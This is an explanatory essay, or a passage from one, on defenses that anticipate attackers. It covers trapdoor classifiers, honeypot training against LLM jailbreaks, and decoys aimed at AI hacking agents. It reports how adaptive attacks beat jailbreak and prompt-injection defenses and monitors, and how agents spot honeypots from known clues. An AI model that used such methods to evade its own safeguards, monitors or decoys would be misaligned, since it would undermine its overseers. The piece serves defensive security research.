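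Suppose a protected model still answers one request in twenty after an attack. The existing defense is meant to reduce that number, while the preference loss is meant to make the remaining answers worthless. The better the existing defense works, the fewer answers the preference loss can affect. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), which extends circuit breaking, reports reducing the success rate of one GCG variant on Llama 3 8B from 14 percent to zero, although some attacks that alter the model's embeddings directly still succeeded.

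On Qwen3 8B, adding the honeypot loss slightly reduced the overall attack success rate. It also reduced the rate of usable harmful answers, and human annotators judged the remaining ones less actionable and often nonsensical. Pandey and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. *Training with Honeypots* reports an average improvement across models, defenses, attacks and judges, so the improvement may not hold for every combination. It also reports that performance on normal tasks was preserved. An earlier workshop version called the intended outputs "non-actionable", but the conference version uses the more modest "reduced-actionability".

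Unlike a trapdoor, this approach has no secret signature or token list for an attacker to discover. It is weakest when the attacker can tell a useful answer from a useless one. A search that relies on a fast automated judge may stop at a honeypot and report success, but an attacker who reads the answers or uses a better judge can reject the honeypot and continue. Pandey and colleagues say that accurate judges are currently too slow, so the defense may still make large automated searches more expensive. But their 5,000 examples could help others train a honeypot-detecting fast judge, which attackers could also use.

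The approach also makes the usual success rate harder to interpret, because a model that answers with convincing nonsense can score as badly as one that gives real help. Judges also miss attacks that succeed. *What Counts as Attack Success?* ran a toxic-language classifier on 1,040 responses to GCG prompts. The classifier flagged three responses but missed all 48 that counted as successful attacks, because harmful instructions often contain no toxic wording.

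### Decoys that answer the attacker

Trapdoors are supposed to make attacks recognizable, but some systems called honeypots must recognize an attack before they can answer it with a decoy. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four cooperating agents to give suspected attackers vague, time-wasting replies over several turns of conversation. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) sends suspicious requests to a separate decoy model and records the exchange. Its router caught 98 percent of attacks in the paper's larger test, but its reported precision implies that it also diverted roughly a quarter of the harmless requests. Decoys must also go unnoticed. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one automated attack agent correctly identified network honeypots 97 percent of the time when its prompt listed specific clues, compared with 19 percent without them.

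## When does a defense that predicts the attacker's behavior hold?

A defense that predicts the attacker's behavior holds if attackers cannot learn what to avoid, have no other way to attack, get very few tries, or don't adapt. Trapdoors in image classifiers meet none of the first three conditions when the attacker has the network's weights, so they hold only against those who run standard attacks without looking for traps. Such attackers may well be common, and catching them is useful, but a detection rate measured on them doesn't apply to attackers who adapt.

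### Average case and worst case

For an image $x$, let $B_\epsilon(x)$ be the set of images within the perturbation budget. Let $w(x,x')$ be 1 if $x'$ lies in that set, fools the classifier and gets past the detector, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a defender tests the attacks $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and gives each a weight $q_i$, its expected share of all attacks. The average success rate is

$$R_{\text{avg}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[w(x,a_i(x))\right],$$

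while the worst case is

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} w(x,x')\right].$$

The average attack success rate depends on which attacks the defender thought of and how common they are, while the worst case depends only on the protected model, the images and the budget. The worst case is at least as high as the average, because every tested attack picks its images from $B_\epsilon(x)$, and it can be much higher. If every image has one undetected adversarial example that none of the tested attacks finds, the average is 0 percent and the worst case is 100 percent.

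On CIFAR-10, with every label protected, the trapdoor defense detected each of the six original attacks at least 95 percent of the time. However, the orthogonal attack of 2021 succeeded on every image against a version of the defense with neuron sampling.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) makes the same point for language models. It measures a defense by the share of an attack's prompts that fail to produce a forbidden output. A defense has to withstand every attack, so its score against any one of them is only an upper bound on its strength.

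The researchers used a deliberately simple rule that the model must never write the word "purple". They trained three models to resist adversarial suffixes, then tested them with other suffixes found before this training. All three models resisted every time. When the researchers searched for suffixes again, this time on the retrained models, the share of prompts resisted fell to 8.7, 7.7 and 0 percent.

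### Who moves last

A table with invented numbers shows why the order matters. The defender plants pattern A or pattern B, and the attacker chooses one of three searches. Each entry is the attacker's success rate in percent.

| Planted pattern | Ordinary search | Search that avoids A | Search that avoids B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 90 |

If 96 percent of attackers use the ordinary search and 2 percent use each of the others, the average success rate is 6.7 percent for either pattern. An attacker who knows which pattern is in place succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the defender could instead see the attack coming and then choose the pattern, the rate would be 5 percent. In symbols, with $r(d,a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ against defense $d$,

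$$\max_a\,\min_d\; r(d,a)\;\le\;\min_d\,\max_a\; r(d,a).$$

The left side is the result when the defender moves last (5 percent here), and the right side is the result when the attacker moves last (90 percent).

A researcher who develops a defense against published attacks has the advantage of moving last, but loses it once the defense is published and attackers can adapt to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured the difference on 12 defenses for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which text from an outsider, such as an email, redirects a model that is working for someone else. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

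Attackers' success rate against one defense trained to resist prompt injection rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent. Circuit breaking failed on every request in a standard set of harmful requests. The honeypot training by Pandey and colleagues can build on circuit breaking, and if circuit breaking fails this way, the training would have to make nearly every harmful answer useless.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defenses. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively broke every case. This matters for traps against jailbreak searches because a planted token can attract an algorithm that follows gradients, but would not obviously influence a person who writes prompts by hand. The adaptive tests of TrapSuffix covered only GCG.

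### The record on images, and whether AI can add to it

Defenses for image classifiers have a similar history. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) breaks thirteen defenses and argues that an attacker learns more from a defense's code than from the paper describing it.

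*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can break defenses on their own. The model gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its unattacked value. The benchmark has 51 defense implementations from public research code and 24 from a course on attacking defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of the 51, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the course exercises, breaking 18 of the 24.

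The trapdoor defense is one of the 51 defenses, and no model broke it. Two of the six agents returned images that left the accuracy unchanged at 37.7 percent, and the results table has no figure for the other four.

This is hardly evidence that trapdoors are robust, since a person had already broken them in two and a half hours. The defense's accuracy without an attack is also far below the 86.9 percent that Shan and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10, so the benchmark may not have run the defense as they intended. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings. Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. The best agent turned only 31 of the 51 programs into a form it could attack, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of a software library. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are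 weak evidence of what current models can do.

### A secret the attacker cannot estimate

Secrecy can take away the attacker's advantage of moving last. In the table, suppose the defender picks A or B by tossing a coin and hides the result. A search that avoids A then succeeds 90 percent of the time if the defender picked A and 5 percent if the defender picked B, or 47.5 percent on average. If the defender chose among ten equally likely patterns, a search that avoids one of them would succeed 13.5 percent of the time on average, given the same two success rates.

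But if the attacker can work out the pattern with probability $p$, the success rate becomes

$$5+85p$$

percent, however many patterns there were to choose from. At $p=0.95$ it is about 86 percent. Trapdoors have this problem, since Carlini could estimate the signature from ordinary attacks.

A secret also adds little protection if one attack works well whatever the secret is. Suppose a search that avoids both patterns succeeds 80 percent of the time against either. Choosing the pattern by coin toss then lowers the attacker's best success rate only from 90 to 80 percent. Sampling a random subset of neurons probably has this weakness, because an attacker can search for an input that lowers the similarity across the whole layer.

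Two of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested relied on secrets. One of them, Data Sentinel, uses what they call a honeypot prompt. It asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the word. Attackers got past it in every case, and the example the researchers print doesn't refer to the secret word.

The other, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task in place of the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. Attacks succeeded 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of the defense and 76 percent of the time without any, so most attacks worked even when the defense was secret.

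A defense can rely on a secret, as cryptography does, when finding the secret would take more computing power than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues distinguish this from a defense that a cluster of graphics processors could defeat in a day. Trapdoors fall far short of cryptographic protection, since the 2021 attack took only minutes.

### No other way in

Even a perfectly hidden trap fails if attackers reach their goal without encountering it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this with an AI agent and a mock web service that held protected records. One page leaked a real access key, and there were several decoys elsewhere on the service. In two sessions, one with fixed decoys and one with decoys that responded to the agent, the agent found the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy.

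Ghifiardi then closed the leak and ran a larger experiment with a smaller model, using 20 sessions for each of three setups:

| Setup | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaks | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, no bait | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The fake key worked as bait when it was placed where the agent was already going to look. However, closing the leak without the fake key prevented just as many exports. The key's added benefit was a way to identify the attacker. Both models were small, there was only one mock service, and with 20 sessions the true export rate in either protected setup could be as high as 16 percent. Still, this is one of the few tests of decoys that includes the same protection without them.

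A trapdoored classifier resembles the first experiment because its natural weaknesses remain alongside the planted one. By Tramèr's proof, a defender who removed the natural weaknesses would have largely solved robust classification, which the trap was meant to avoid having to do. The trap would then serve mainly as an alarm, like the fake key.

### Few chances to try

A trap can also hold if attackers have to experiment where the defender can see them. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and otherwise sets off an alarm. If nobody responds to the alarms, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance ($1-0.95^{50}$) of succeeding at least once. If the defender blocks the attacker's account at the first alarm, the chance stays at 5 percent. The attacker would then need 50 accounts to get back to 92 percent, so the protection depends on how hard new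 accounts are to get.

None of this limits an attacker who has the weights. They can run thousands of steps on a private copy, estimate the signature and discard every image too similar to it. They can then submit only the image that remains, so the defender sees one harmless-looking query.

Limiting queries and hiding the detector's scores are more useful when the model's owner keeps it private. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacks access to both the scores and the decisions of four detectors. Three detectors let through more than 90 percent of attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent. A service that returned no scores and blocked repeat offenders might do better.

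### What it is worth to catch attackers who don't adapt

A defender may reasonably care about how well a defense works on average. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, describe security as making a breach prohibitively difficult rather than impossible. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tried, say that detectors are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Shan and colleagues' results support using trapdoors this way, since their detector caught most of the standard attacks they tested.

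The defense's value depends on whether the mix of attackers stays the same. If a share $s$ of attackers adapts to pattern A in the table, the overall attack success rate is $5+85s$ percent. That is 6.7 percent if 2 percent of attackers adapt and 47.5 percent if half do. The share will tend to rise, because attackers who fail have a reason to change their method and can copy what worked for others. The average also counts every attack equally, but the few attackers who bother to adapt may be the ones who can do the most harm.

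Raising the attacker's costs has a similar limitation. Suppose it costs $F$ to develop an attack and $c$ to run it on each target. Over $n$ targets, the cost per target is

$$\frac{F}{n}+c.$$

A defense that raises only $F$ offers little protection once somebody shares the method. Carlini's two and a half hours, spread over 1,000 images, come to nine seconds per image. In the "purple" experiment, retraining one model lengthened the search for a suffix from 500 steps to 2,300 and tripled the suffix's length, but the attacker could then use the same suffix on many prompts. Language models may also lower $F$. Each attempt in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between 51 cents and $3.74, although most attempts on research code failed.

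Decoys on a network can raise $c$, because an attacker has to deal with them again on each new network. Tracebit (2026), a security company that promotes such decoys, reports that a combination of deceptive measures kept one AI agent busy for 81 minutes instead of 9. Average spending on the model rose from $5.55 to $21.77 per run, while the number of objectives it reached fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Each objective therefore cost about $20 instead of $2.30. An attacker who expects to gain only a few dollars might give up, but the increase would hardly matter to one who is after valuable data.

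### Decoys whose workings attackers cannot read

Network decoys have an advantage over trapdoors in published models because an attacker normally has to contact a machine to learn whether it is a honeypot, and the defender can record the contact. Someone who holds a classifier's weights can study the trapdoor without alerting anyone. Bridges and colleagues add that the mere possibility of honeypots slows attackers down by giving them a reason to check each machine first and to try known methods before risking a valuable new one.

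Alarms from network decoys also tend to be more reliable than alarms from a detector that screens images for attacks. A detector with a 5 percent false positive rate raises 50,000 false alarms for every million harmless images. If there are 100 attacks among those images and the detector catches 95, only about one alarm in 530 is real. An unused account or a fake key should set off almost no false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

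That assumption is weaker when legitimate users also use AI agents. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, an agent with a valid key in its instructions found the fake key, used it instead and lost access. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding in ways that are easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block.

Attackers can still learn a lot about network decoys in advance. Only a defender's customizations stay secret, and many defenders install the same open-source programs and keep the default settings. Bridges and colleagues describe a study in which 20 signatures were enough to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet.

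### Do AI agents take the bait?

In *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the security company Horizon3.ai summarizes *Honeyquest for LLMs*, a study by its researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. The researchers showed 21 language models 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web server responses, and asked which items the models would attack. The items included harmless ones, real weaknesses and traps. The models chose to attack the traps 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for 47 people in an earlier study. The most cautious model did so 61 percent of the time.

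When models named a trap in their reasoning, they still chose it 73 percent of the time. Models that recognized more traps were no better at avoiding them. One model named traps in 98 percent of its answers and attacked 73 percent of the traps, while another named them in 10 percent of its answers and attacked 68 percent.

The models also picked out 77.6 percent of the real weaknesses, compared with 44 percent for people. The models therefore chose traps and real weaknesses about equally often, which suggests that they marked most things that looked exploitable. Placing traps among real weaknesses made people 22 percent less likely to choose the real ones, but the models showed no statistically detectable drop. This supports using traps as an alarm, but not to distract an AI attacker from real targets.

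The study did not observe actual attacks. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory. Marking a trap therefore had no consequences, whereas a real attacker could lose access.

Tracebit tested agents that take actions and reports that, in 95.9 percent of the runs that ended in a compromise, decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded. It also found that telling a model that deception may be present can greatly reduce how often it takes full control of a system. hrbrmstr notes that this conflicts with the Horizon3.ai study, in which awareness made little difference. Differences in the test environment, the prompts or the kinds of decoy could explain the conflict.

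Specific knowledge has a much clearer effect on recognition. The rise from 19 to 97 percent mentioned in *Say Shibboleth* comes from *Rouxii*, by Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026). They built an AI agent for penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They tested it with each of three language models against several well-known open-source honeypots. In one version, the agent received the raw responses from each service. In the other, it was also told which features of the responses are typical of honeypots and given a rule for interpreting them.

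With the first version of the prompt, the agent correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots, and with the second it identified 979. False alarms on a genuine login service fell from 7 in 142 to 1 in 142, so the agent wasn't calling everything a honeypot. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that the framing of the evidence matters, because the telltale features appeared in the responses about equally often in both versions. But the second prompt supplied most of the answer, so the result shows that a model can apply known clues very reliably. It doesn't show that a general warning would let the model recognize an unfamiliar decoy.

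Better decoys may restore some of the defender's advantage. *Honeyval* (2026) compares web honeypots that use a language model to write responses with ones that follow fixed rules. AI attackers, including the most capable models, detected the language-model honeypots far less often and spent much longer interacting with them. A honeypot that writes new responses has fewer fixed features that an attacker's prompt could list.

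An attacker may also recognize a decoy and still attack it, as the agent in *Rouxii* sometimes did. However, in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) developed an attacker that uses its suspicions to decide which machines to skip, and found that this helped it use a limited budget effectively.

Defenders can also exploit an attacker's caution about decoys. Tracebit planted a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Across four models, runs that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40, and some agents stopped early because they believed the report. This defense also relies on predicting that the attacker will believe the report, so it fails when an agent ignores the report and tests the targets itself.
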